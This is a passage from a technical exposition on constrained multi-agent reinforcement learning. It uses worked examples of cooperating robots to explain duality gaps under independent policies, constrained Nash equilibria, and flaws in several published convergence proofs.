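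A single agent can average any two of its policies. For example, the cleaning robot could toss a coin before the first step to decide whether to always clean or always rest. The occupation measure of this plan is halfway between those of the two policies, and dividing it by the time spent in each state gives an ordinary policy with the same measure. The set of occupation measures is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

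The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses the best achievable value as a function of the limit, $P(d)$. If one policy is best under the limit $d_1$ and another under $d_2$, their average costs at most the average of the two limits, so

$$P\Big(\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}\Big)\ \ge\ \frac{P(d_1)+P(d_2)}{2}.$$

This makes $P$ concave. Each multiplier is the slope of a line that lies on or above the curve, and the best multiplier gives the line that is lowest at the limit. When the curve is concave, this line touches it at the limit, so there is no duality gap. For the cleaning robot, $P(d)=d/3$ up to 3 units, and the slope of $1/3$ is the multiplier found earlier. If the curve dipped at the limit, the line would pass above it, and the duality gap would be the distance between the line and the curve there.

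The result still holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. If the network can approximate every policy to within $\varepsilon$ in each state, the occupation measure changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But the result can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a single-agent example with a positive duality gap.

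### Two doors

Two robots carry a table through door A or door B. They choose at the same moment and earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. On average, they may cross together through door A in at most half of all attempts, and the same limit applies to door B.

If both robots can see the same coin toss, they go through A on heads and B on tails. They always earn 1 and meet both limits.

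Now suppose they choose independently, robot 1 taking door A with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$. The probabilities of a joint crossing are $m=pq$ for door A and $n=(1-p)(1-q)$ for door B. The team's expected reward is $m+n$, and both $m$ and $n$ must be at most $1/2$. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so

$$\sqrt m+\sqrt n\ \le\ \frac{p+q}{2}+\frac{(1-p)+(1-q)}{2}=1,$$

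with equality when $p=q$. Squaring the equality gives $m+n=1-2\sqrt{mn}$, so the robots do best when they use the doors as unequally as the limits allow. With $m=1/2$, both choose A with probability $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.707$, and $n=(1-0.707)^2\approx0.086$. The best expected reward is

$$m+n=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586.$$

In the remaining 41% of attempts, the robots choose different doors.

The multipliers cannot detect this loss. With prices $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ on joint crossings, the Lagrangian is

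$$L=(1-\lambda_A)\,m+(1-\lambda_B)\,n+\frac{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}{2}.$$

If at least one price is 1 or less, the robots maximise the Lagrangian by always using the cheaper door together, which gives $1+|\lambda_A-\lambda_B|/2$. If both prices exceed 1, they maximise it by choosing different doors, which gives $(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)/2$, a value above 1. The lowest maximum over all prices is therefore 1, reached at any equal prices up to 1. The duality gap is $1-0.586=0.414$.

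The curve dips between two settings of the limits. If the limits are 1 for door A and 0 for door B, the robots can always use A and earn 1. If the limits are reversed, they can always use B and also earn 1. Halfway between these settings, where both limits are $1/2$, a concave curve would be at least 1, but independent robots earn only 0.586.

### The gap is the value of a shared coin

Chen and colleagues describe the missing convexity with an equation. For two agents, an occupation measure $x$ comes from a product policy only if, in every state $s$ and for all actions $a^1$ and $a^2$,

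$$x(s,a^1,a^2)\sum_{b^1,b^2}x(s,b^1,b^2)=\Big(\sum_{b^2}x(s,a^1,b^2)\Big)\Big(\sum_{b^1}x(s,b^1,a^2)\Big).$$

In a problem with one state, this is the usual independence condition that the probability of a pair of actions equals the product of the two separate probabilities. "Both always A" and "both always B" each satisfy it, but their average does not, because it puts probability $1/2$ on both robots choosing A, while the product of the separate probabilities is $1/4$. Larger teams need one such condition for each agent against all the others.

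Adding these conditions to the linear programme for a constrained MDP describes the team's problem exactly, but the conditions are quadratic and the programme is no longer convex. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this form. The difficulty comes from combining constraints with independence, because a single agent with constraints has the ordinary linear programme and a team without constraints has a deterministic best policy.

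That last fact also shows what the gap measures. For fixed multipliers, the team has an ordinary problem without constraints, so some deterministic joint policy is best. A deterministic policy involves no randomness to correlate, so independent agents can follow it. The dual value is therefore the same whether or not the agents can correlate their actions. If they can, the team is in effect a single agent and has no duality gap, so the dual value equals the best reward that correlated agents can earn. It follows that

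$$\Delta=V(\text{best joint policy})-V(\text{best product policy}),$$

where both policies must meet the limits. The gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy needs correlated actions. More expressive neural networks do not help, since the agents are losing reward to independence and not to poor approximation. (Chen and colleagues note that others found a similar gap in potential games in 2023.)

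The problem does not arise for budget-coupled agents when the limits apply only to expected use. As the section on dividing budgets explained, separate policies can then match the reward and expected cost of any joint policy, so $\Delta=0$. The multipliers are therefore reliable for robots that clean separate rooms under such limits, but not for robots that carry a table together.

### What a primal-dual method does at the doors

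Suppose both multipliers, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the method solves the team's problem exactly at each iteration. Neither door is better at first, so suppose both robots choose A. They exceed its limit by 0.5, and $\lambda_A$ rises to 0.05 while $\lambda_B$ stays at zero. Door B now has the lower penalty, so both robots switch to B. Then $\lambda_B$ rises to 0.05 and $\lambda_A$ falls back to zero, so the robots return to A. The method alternates forever, and each policy it produces exceeds one limit by 0.5.

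Chen and colleagues reanalysed primal-dual methods with the gap taken into account. Their algorithm runs for $T$ iterations and then picks one of its policies at random. They state that its expected reward falls short of the best product policy by at most order $1/\sqrt T$, and that

$$\sum_k\Lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{violation of limit }k\big]\ \le\ \frac{C}{\sqrt T}+2\Delta,\qquad \Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\delta_k}\Big(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+2\Delta\Big).$$

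Here $\Lambda_k$ is the highest value the algorithm allows for multiplier $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the slack that some policy leaves under limit $k$. With more iterations, the first term on the right goes to zero, but $2\Delta$ remains. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ beyond $2\Delta$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Even this bound is too low if we count each policy's violations separately. In the two-door problem, $\gamma=0$ and robots that choose different doors leave a slack of $1/2$ under both limits, so $\Lambda_k\approx5.66$. After many iterations, the bound would limit the total violation to $0.83/5.66\approx0.15$, but every policy has a violation of 0.5. The bound also fails in the paper's own example of a positive gap, where the left-hand side is 1.83 and the right-hand side approaches 1.5.

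The last step of the proof is wrong because it chooses a new reference value at every iteration, while the argument compares the algorithm's multipliers with one fixed value. With a fixed reference, the proof covers only netted violation, in which slack at one iteration offsets an excess at another. At the doors, the netted violation is close to zero despite the large gap, because the robots use each door in half of the iterations.

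If the team draws one of these policies at random and keeps it, it will break the same limit in every later attempt. If it draws again for each attempt and both robots follow the same draw, the team is again using a shared coin.

### A method without multipliers

Chen and colleagues also propose a primal method, which works on the policies directly. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It estimates the constraint values in random order until it finds one that violates its limit by more than a tolerance $\eta$. That constraint becomes the target. If there is none, the reward is the target.
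2. Each agent makes actions more likely if they improve the target, assuming that the other agents keep their current policies:

$$\pi^i_{t+1}(a^i\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi^i_t(a^i\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^i(s,a^i)\big).$$

The value $Q^i(s,a^i)$ is the target's expected value for the team if agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Because each agent updates only its own probabilities, the result is always a product policy. At the end, the method picks a policy at random from the iterations in which the reward was the target.

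The duality gap plays no part here, but a different gap takes its place. An agent's local advantage $A^i$ is the gain from changing its action alone, and the joint advantage $A$ is the gain from the whole team's action. The advantage gap is the largest difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the local ones, over all states, actions and product policies:

$$\zeta=\sup_{s,a,\pi}\Big|A(s,a)-\sum_{i}A^i(s,a^i)\Big|.$$

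After $T$ iterations with $N$ agents, the shortfall in reward and the violation of each limit are both at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{T(1-\gamma)^5}}+\frac{\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ refers to the reward in the first case and to the constraints in the second. The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples to bring the first term down to $\varepsilon$, fewer than the primal-dual method.

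The advantage gap is zero if and only if the team's value function is a sum of separate functions, one for each agent's action. Coordination tasks are far from meeting this condition. When both robots always use door A, either one loses 1 by switching alone, but they lose nothing by switching together. The local advantages add up to −2 while the joint advantage is 0, so $\zeta=2$. The proof's explicit bound on the lost reward then exceeds 4, even though the reward in this task is never more than 1.

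Two examples from the paper, adapted here to the doors, show that neither method is always better. Both are repeated tasks with a discount factor of $1/2$. In the first, the robots earn 1 for choosing the same door, and they must cross together through each door in at least $1/16$ of the steps. In the second, they earn a reward only when they cross together through A, but they must choose the same door at least 90% of the time.

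| | Use each door at least 1/16 of the time | Choose the same door 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best product policy | Both favour the same door, with probability 0.75 | Both always choose A |
| Duality gap, per step | 0.375 | 0 |
| Primal-dual method | Breaks a limit at every iteration | Optimal after one iteration |
| Primal method | Near-optimal from suitable starting policies | Never meets the limit from some starting policies |

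In the first example, the robots need to use the second door in only one step out of 16, but they lose 37.5% of their reward if they act independently, without a shared signal.

The primal method's results depend heavily on the starting policies. In the first example, the proof requires each robot to begin with a probability between 0.2 and 0.45 of choosing a given door, close to the optimal 0.25. In simulations with a step size of 0.001, the policies met both limits after 2,500 iterations. But if both robots start at a probability of 0.5, the update rule never changes their policies, because neither robot gains by changing alone, and they earn a reward of only 0.5 per step.

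In the second example, the method fails whenever the two robots' probabilities of choosing A add up to 1. If they start at 0.7 and 0.3, each robot moves towards the door that the other usually chooses. The probabilities approach 0.5 and 0.5, where the robots choose the same door only half the time. Starting with every action equally likely, which is a common choice, also meets this condition. In practice, sampling errors would probably push the robots away from 0.5 and 0.5, though they might then agree on B, which earns almost nothing.

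### Two theorems that seem to rule out the gap

The year before, Khan and Subramanian (2023) had stated in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* that teams have no duality gap. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agents' observations may reveal only part of the state. A longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023), repeats the theorem and builds a primal-dual learning method on it.

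In both papers, an agent's policy can depend on the time step, everything the team has observed, and the agent's own observations and past actions. Both also state that the agents randomise independently, without common randomness. The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, bounded constraint costs, and objective costs that are bounded below.

The two-door problem meets all these conditions if the task ends after the robots make one attempt. Under the theorem, its gap should be zero, but it is 0.414, so the theorem is false as stated.

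The proof fails for the same reason as the attempt to average two product policies. It assumes that each agent draws a policy at random before the start, independently of the others, and then applies a minimax theorem that requires the set of such draws to be convex. The set is not convex in the sense the proof needs, because it contains "both robots draw A" and "both robots draw B" but not their average, a shared coin toss that makes the robots' draws dependent. Averaging each robot's probabilities separately does give a convex set, but the Lagrangian is then no longer convex on it.

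In longer tasks, the disagreement partly disappears because Chen and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state, whereas Khan and Subramanian's agents can also use a clock. In the example where each door needs a joint crossing in $1/16$ of the steps, the discounted weights of the steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2. Robots that use door B at the fourth step and door A at every other step give B a weight of 1/8, or $1/16$ of the total. They meet both requirements and always choose the same door, so the gap is zero for policies that can depend on time.

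Khan and Subramanian have since revised their position. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025) states that strong duality in general requires the team to randomise jointly.

### A common signal, or taking turns

The most direct remedy is to give the agents a common random signal $w$. The joint policy then becomes a mixture of product policies:

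$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_w\Pr(w)\prod_i\pi^i(a^i\mid s,w).$$

This can represent any joint policy, because every distribution over a finite number of joint actions is a mixture of deterministic choices. The signal can also be simple, because a team with $K$ limits on expected costs needs to draw from at most $K+1$ deterministic plans, by a standard result on linear programmes.

Khan and Subramanian (2025) prove that, with finitely many possible observations, the agents need only one joint random draw before the start, not a new signal at every step. The draw assigns each agent a deterministic plan, which it then follows using its own observations. Plans drawn this way produce the same occupation measures as a coordinator who randomises at every step using the information that all agents share. Robots that load the same random seed before they separate could therefore match that coordinator without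 communicating again.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) trains independent agents to reproduce the behaviour of a joint policy. Without a common signal, the agents fail on tasks in which exactly one of two agents should take an action, even if the joint policy is perfect. A public random signal solves this, but the paper notes that deployed systems cannot always have the channel it requires.

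The robots can take turns if they have a common clock, using A for the first table, B for the second, and so on. They always earn 1, and each door gets half of the crossings over time. Under a discounted limit, the schedule needs a small correction because earlier steps count more. With $\gamma=0.9$ and one table per step, robots that start with A give it a discounted share of $1/(1+\gamma)\approx0.526$.

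A shared coin gives each door a probability of $1/2$ at every attempt, so it meets a limit on expected use even if the robots carry only one table. Taking turns meets the limit only as an average over many tables. Losing count also does more harm when the robots take turns. If they are one table out of step, they always choose different doors and earn nothing, while robots at different places in the same random sequence still earn about 0.5 on average.

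### Multipliers that never settle

A fixed schedule has to be planned in advance. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the multipliers create the schedule while the agents act. In its task, $N$ robots patrol $M > N$ regions, and at least one robot must be in region $m$ for a share $c_m$ of the time.

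As in the earlier coin example, converged multipliers may not be enough, even without a duality gap. Agorio and colleagues illustrate this with a single robot and two regions. When the multipliers are equal, staying in one region has the same value as alternating between the two.

Their solution treats the multipliers as part of the state. During training, each robot learns a policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid s^i,\lambda)$ for many randomly chosen values of $\lambda$. After training, the policies stay fixed, but the multipliers change after every round of $T_0$ steps:

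$$\lambda_m\leftarrow\big[(1-\alpha)\lambda_m+\eta\,(c_m-\bar r_m)\big]_+,$$

where $\bar r_m$ is the share of the round in which region $m$ had a robot, $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is a small leak. Suppose each of the two regions needs a robot 40% of the time and $\eta=0.1$. Leaving aside the leak, the multiplier of the empty region rises by 0.04 per round and that of the occupied one falls by 0.06, unless it is already zero. Once the empty region has the higher multiplier, the robot moves there.

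In a team, the multipliers also serve as the common signal. For a given $\lambda$, the robots choose independently, but they all respond to the same $\lambda$, so they change their plans together. At the two doors, robots that always choose the door with the lower penalty would alternate between A and B, as the primal-dual method did during training. In training, the alternation meant that the method never found an allowed policy, but here it is how the team meets its limits.

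An earlier version of the method, *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), already used oscillating multipliers. The 2025 paper allows for unreliable communication. Each robot keeps its own copy of the multipliers and tells its neighbours, with one bit per region, whether it knows of a robot there. Each possible link works with probability $p$ at any step. The expected error in a robot's copy is at most

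$$\frac{\eta\,d_G}{\alpha\,T_0\,p},$$

where $d_G$ is the greatest number of links between any two robots. Without the leak $\alpha$, errors from successive rounds could accumulate without bound.

The main theorem guarantees that, with probability 1, the long-run share of time with a robot in region $m$ is at least $c_m-\sqrt{\alpha M}$. This bound holds for individual runs, not just in expectation. The proof does not require a zero duality gap. In the ideal case, the robots go to the regions with the highest multipliers, which keeps the multipliers bounded. Each multiplier adds up past shortfalls, so if it stays bounded, the average shortfall must become small.

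The leak weakens this guarantee. With six regions, the permitted shortfall is at most 0.05 only if $\alpha$ is at most about 0.0004. Such a small leak requires either small steps or long rounds, so the robots react more slowly. Alternatively, the team can aim for a share of $c_m+\sqrt{\alpha M}$, if it has enough robots.

The theorem also assumes that the required shares add up to at most $N-1$. It therefore guarantees a total of at most 4 for five robots and nothing for a single robot, although alternating clearly works in the example above. It also assumes that a robot can stay in a region once it is there, that training finds nearly optimal policies for all multipliers, and that small differences between the robots' copies have little effect on coverage. The last condition may fail near a tie, where a small difference can send two robots to the same region.

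In simulations, five robots patrolled six regions and met the requirements in every run. The task had no reward to maximise beyond these requirements, so neither the theorem nor the simulations show how large the optimality gap would be in a task with such a reward.

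## What is guaranteed if agents settle for an equilibrium?

Researchers know of no efficient way to find the best product policy under shared limits. Much of the theory therefore has a weaker goal, which is to find a joint policy that meets the limits and that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. This is easier because, when only one agent changes its policy, the others are part of its environment. That agent faces a single-agent constrained MDP, which a linear programme can solve.

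A joint policy of this kind is a constrained Nash policy. Let $V^i$ be agent $i$'s expected reward and $\pi^{-i}$ the policies of all the other agents. A joint policy $\pi$ that meets the limits is an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash policy if

$$V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\ \le\ V^i(\pi)+\varepsilon$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\tilde\pi^i$ with which the team would still meet the limits. The definition ignores changes that would break a limit, so a limit can hold a bad joint policy in place.

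### Games with a potential

When agents have conflicting rewards, even a Nash policy is hard to compute. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, therefore introduced a class of games in which a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy records what every agent gains by changing its own policy:

$$V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})=\Phi(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-\Phi(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

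A team with one common reward is a special case in which $\Phi$ is the team's value. Budget-coupled agents are another, even if each maximizes only its own reward, because $\Phi$ can be the sum of their values.

Whenever an agent improves its own reward, $\Phi$ rises by the same amount. Since $\Phi$ cannot rise forever, improvements of at least $\varepsilon$ must stop after a finite number of steps. Alatur and colleagues use this in an algorithm where agents take turns improving. They also prove that the feasible policy with the highest $\Phi$ is a constrained Nash policy. The best policy for a team with a common reward is therefore an equilibrium, but the team may stop at a much worse one.

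The potential property may hold only approximately, for example if team members have slightly different rewards. Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, allow an error of up to $\alpha$ in the equation above. They show that an approximate constrained Nash policy exists whenever some stationary policy meets the limits. Their learning algorithm assumes that each agent has an efficient solver for single-agent constrained MDPs.

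### Two robots that cannot speed up

Suppose two robots lift a table, each either slowly or fast. The table tips if their speeds differ.

| | Robot 2 lifts slowly | Robot 2 lifts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts slowly | Reward 1, table stays level | Reward 5, table tips |
| Robot 1 lifts fast | Reward 5, table tips | Reward 10, table stays level |

Without a limit on tipping, each robot does better by lifting fast whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the best policy, in which both lift fast. If the table must never tip, "both slow" is also a constrained Nash policy, because a robot that sped up alone would raise the reward but tip the table. The team then earns 1 instead of 10, and "both slow" would still be an equilibrium if the best policy earned 1,000.

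Allowing a little tipping barely helps. If the robots lift fast with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $1+4p+4q+pq$ and the probability of tipping is $C=p+q-2pq$. With a limit of 0.1 on $C$, there are equilibria in which both robots nearly always lift slowly, and the best of them has $p=q\approx0.053$ and a reward of about 1.43. A rearrangement shows why the robots are stuck:

$$(1-2p)(1-2q)=1-2C.$$

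If $C$ is below $1/2$, the left-hand side is positive, so $p$ and $q$ are either both below $1/2$ or both above it. The allowed policies therefore form two separate pieces. The robots cannot move gradually from one piece to the other without breaking the limit, even if they adjust their probabilities at the same time. Robots with a shared coin could make this move by gradually choosing "both fast" more often.

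The duality gap is zero in this example. With a multiplier of zero, the best policy is "both fast", which never tips the table. A primal-dual method that solves the joint problem exactly would therefore find it at once, but a method that starts at "both slow" and always stays within the limit would not.

Agents that share a budget can also get stuck at a poor equilibrium. In the earlier example with a budget of 6 units, the best division gave 4 to the robot in the filthy room and 2 to the robot in the nearly clean one, for a total value of 15. If they start with 2 and 4 instead, the total is 12. The first robot cannot use more without exceeding the budget, and the second would lower the team's reward by using less, so this is an equilibrium even if both robots want to maximise the total. Requiring a common multiplier would rule out this equilibrium, because another unit is worth 2 to the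 first robot and the second robot's last unit is worth only 0.5.

### Learning at the same time

Taking turns requires coordination. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024), all agents instead learn at once. Each agent observes the common state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost that is the same for everyone, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

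Their algorithm, iProxCMPG, approximates a series of proximal steps, which keep each new policy close to the previous one. Written for rewards to be maximised, a step from $\pi_t$ solves

$$\max_\pi\ \Phi(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi_t\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi-\pi_t\|^2+\beta\le d,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\beta$ a small safety margin. The original problem is not convex, but with a small enough $\eta$ the squared distance makes each of these smaller problems convex. It also tightens the constraint, so the solution always costs at most $d-\beta$. As the steps become shorter, the extra term vanishes and only the margin $\beta$ remains.

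To solve each small problem, the agents repeat a simple update:

1. If the estimated cost is below $d-\beta$ plus a tolerance, every agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its own reward.
2. Otherwise, every agent changes its policy in the direction that lowers the cost.
3. In both cases, the update also pulls the policy back towards $\pi_t$.

The tolerance shrinks to zero over the repetitions. Agents don't need to know $\Phi$, because in a potential game the gradient of an agent's reward with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$. The method has no multipliers, so a duality gap does not affect it.

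However, it does not escape the trap in the lifting example. Suppose the limit on tipping is 0.1, the robots start at "both slow", and they solve each proximal problem exactly. With $1/(2\eta)=4$, no margin, and distance measured in $p$ and $q$, both probabilities rise from 0 to 0.044, then to 0.052, and approach 0.053. Each proximal problem is convex, so its allowed policies form one connected piece that contains the current policy, and the robots can never reach "both fast". The algorithm's guarantee holds, but the team earns 1.43 instead of 10.

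### What independent learning assumes

The convergence theorem of Jordan and colleagues has three conditions, one of which is that the agents start from a policy strictly within the limit. Robots that can rest have such a policy, but in general finding one for a team may be as hard as minimising the cost over all joint policies.

The next condition is a constraint qualification. There must be a single $\zeta>0$ such that, from any policy strictly within the limit, the tightened constraint allows some policy with a slack of at least $\zeta$. This excludes problems in which the agents could approach the limit and find no nearby policy that reduces the cost by a useful amount.

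The last condition concerns coverage. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to it in an episode, then

$$D=\max_{\pi,s}\frac{d^\pi(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

must be finite. If every episode starts with the table on the floor, $\mu$ is zero for all the states in which the table is in the air, and $D$ is infinite. With 100 states and uniformly random starts, $D$ is at most 100 times the longest expected episode. The theorem therefore assumes that episodes can start in every state the robots might reach, which removes much of the difficulty of exploration.

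With exact gradients, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash policy. When agents estimate gradients from their own episodes, they have to give every action at least a small probability, because otherwise the estimates can vary without bound. The total number of samples is then the product of three quantities, apart from logarithmic factors:

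$$\underbrace{\varepsilon^{-2}}_{\text{proximal steps}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon^{-3}}_{\text{updates per step}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon^{-2}}_{\text{samples per update}}=\varepsilon^{-7}.$$

Halving the target error thus takes 128 times as much data. The best comparable rate without constraints is $\varepsilon^{-5}$, which means 32 times as much data. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether constraints really make learning this much harder.

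The theorem guarantees that one of the policies the algorithm produces is nearly an equilibrium in expectation, but it doesn't identify which one, and the algorithm simply returns the last. The agents also aren't fully independent, because they must all run the same algorithm and use a shared random number to select the same update as their new policy after each proximal step. In simulations with up to eight factories choosing between clean and dirty production, the policies converged and approximately met a required minimum of total production.

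### Multipliers again

In 2025, Feng, Dorothy and Fu, in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, returned to a primal-dual method. At each iteration, an existing algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash policy for the game without constraints, with rewards $r^i-\lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ then rises or falls according to the cost of that policy. After $T$ iterations, the method draws one of its policies at random. The paper states that both the gain still available to any agent and the expected constraint violation are of order

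$$\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

One version gives later iterations more weight in the draw, which reduces part of the error by a factor of $\log T$. The agents don't need a feasible starting policy, but the analysis assumes they know the exact cost of each policy.

It also assumes a strong form of Slater's condition, which normally requires only that the constraints can be met with some slack. Here, each agent must be able to keep the team's cost at least $u>0$ below the limit by itself, whatever the other agents do. Feng and colleagues test this by solving a two-player game for each agent, in which the agent tries to lower the cost and all the others act as one opponent trying to raise it.

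In the lifting example, if the opponent tosses a fair coin, the table tips half the time whatever the other robot does. The condition therefore fails for any limit up to $1/2$, which includes every case where the robots were trapped. It also fails for many ordinary teams. For example, if nine robots overload a cable by cleaning at full speed, a tenth cannot fix this by resting.

Feng and colleagues state that there is no duality gap under this condition. A small game from Alatur and colleagues is a counterexample for product policies, and both papers require a Nash policy to be a product policy. Two agents choose between actions 1 and 2. The team earns 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 otherwise. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may be at most $1/2$. Either agent can bring the cost to zero by choosing 1, so the condition holds with $u=1/2$.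 The best product policy has both agents choose 2 with probability 0.707 and earns 3.09, but the dual value at the best multiplier is 3.5.

The duality proof fails because averaging two product policies requires correlated actions, as in the example of the two doors. The convergence proof does not rely on the false claim, since it uses duality only for one agent while the others keep their policies fixed. But it changes the reference multiplier at every iteration when bounding the constraint violation, which is the same mistake as in Chen and colleagues' analysis of primal-dual methods.

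Suppose the algorithm always finds the equilibrium with the highest potential in the game above. While $\lambda$ is below 1, both agents choose 2, the cost is $1/2$ over the limit, and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, both choose 1, the cost is $1/2$ under the limit, and $\lambda$ falls. In the long run, half of the policies break the limit by $1/2$, so the expected violation of a randomly drawn policy is about 0.25, which exceeds the paper's bound of about 0.016 for a million iterations.

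The output works only as a mixture, with both agents following a new common draw on every attempt. They then earn 3.5 on average, and their average cost is exactly at the limit. The common draw acts as a shared coin, as in the example of the two doors, so the result is not a Nash policy by the paper's definition.

Feng and colleagues calculate that about $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples are needed in total if a turn-taking algorithm solves the game at each iteration. They write that this matches the rate of Jordan and colleagues, but that rate is $\varepsilon^{-7}$, and the $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rate is that of Alatur and colleagues' turn-taking method.

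### A sequence instead of a single policy

The agents could also follow the alternating policies one after another. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) proposes such a method, in which the agents solve the game for the current multiplier, simulate costs and rewards over a fixed horizon, update the multiplier and solve the next game. The paper proves that the sequence of solutions is a nonstationary Nash solution of the constrained game, meaning its policies change over time. In the game above, such a sequence would meet the limit on average over time, much as oscillating multipliers did for the patrolling robots.

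The method requires simulated trajectories and the solution of a complete game in every round, so it does not show how agents could learn those solutions from limited experience. Its follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own constraint and multiplier, although an agent's cost may depend on what the others do. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* adds uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Computing an exact equilibrium is then intractable, so the paper solves a relaxed problem, which gives an exact equilibrium only when the relaxation is tight.

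### Limits on every state

All these methods limit expected total costs. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires a safety condition $h(s)\ge0$ to hold in every state the team visits. Game theorists usually call an equilibrium in which joint constraints restrict the agents' choices a generalised Nash equilibrium.

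Meeting such a limit now does not ensure that the team can keep meeting it. A table that moves towards a wall at 2 metres per step and can slow by 1 metre per step needs 3 metres to stop. At 2 metres from the wall it has not hit anything, but a collision is inevitable. The team therefore has to stay within a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. Li and Azizan identify this set with a safety value:

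$$V_h(s)=\min_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(s_t),$$

where $s_0=s$, the later states follow from the team's safety policy, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The value is negative if the team will violate the condition at some point.

Each agent learns a safety policy, which ignores rewards, and a task policy. Both improve one agent at a time:

1. The agents update their safety policies to raise $V_h$, which can only enlarge the known safe set.
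2. Outside that set, each agent's task policy copies its safety policy.
3. Inside the set, each agent chooses the action with the highest expected team reward among those that keep the next state in the set, given the other agents' current actions.

The last step always has at least one allowed action, because the team's current joint action already keeps the team in the safe set. Updating one agent at a time also saves computation. For ten robots with four actions each, a round of updates compares 40 actions per state, whereas a joint update would compare about a million joint actions.

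Li and Azizan prove that the safety policies converge to a Nash equilibrium and the task policies to a generalised Nash equilibrium, but they give no convergence rate. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and exact evaluation of the policies in every state, which requires a known model or complete data.

The team can lose reward at both levels. In the lifting example with no tipping allowed, the task policies can remain at "both slow". The safety policies can get stuck too. Suppose the robots can stop the table only if both brake, and one robot braking alone swings it into the wall. If neither brakes at first, neither can improve safety by changing only its own policy. The algorithm then treats as unsafe some states from which the robots could stop in time by braking together, and the team loses any reward available there.

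For larger problems, Li and Azizan approximate the method with neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC. It cannot list all the safe actions when actions are continuous, so it penalises unsafe ones with a multiplier for each agent. The convergence proof does not cover this version. The safety value also leaves little room for error. When the team stays safe forever, discounting shrinks later margins towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. A slightly low estimate makes a safe state appear unsafe. (Li and Azizan note that other ways of discounting would also work.)

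The experiments compared MADAC with other methods on six MuJoCo tasks, with two to four agents and five training runs per method. The robots had to run as fast as possible while staying upright and, in most tasks, below a speed limit. MADAC received much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with no more violations. Part of this lead may come from HASAC, the unconstrained algorithm on which MADAC builds. HASAC reuses old data and HAPPO does not, and in the four-legged Ant tasks both HASAC and MADAC received far more reward than HAPPO.

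During training, the agents violated the constraints set on every state. In the HalfCheetah tasks, MADAC first learned to run fast, violating the constraints heavily, and later slowed down enough to meet them. MACPO had fewer violations early on because it took longer to learn to run.

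## Why do constraints make it harder for a team to explore?

A team can satisfy many constraints by doing nothing. Robots that stand still don't collide, and they use little power. A single agent usually stops being inactive once it finds an action that earns a reward, but a team may stay inactive much longer because cooperative rewards often appear only when several agents take the right actions at the same time.

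### Three rovers at one site

Suppose a team of three rovers earns a reward only if all three are at a site at the same time. If each gets there with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the team succeeds with probability $0.2^3=0.008$, or once in 125 episodes on average. If a penalty on collisions halves each rover's chance of getting there, the team's probability of success falls eightfold to 0.001. If the site required six rovers, it would fall 64-fold.

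Spare rovers raise the chance of success but don't remove this effect. If a site requires any three of six rovers, the probability of success is 9.9% when each rover arrives with probability 0.2 and 1.6% when each arrives with probability 0.1.

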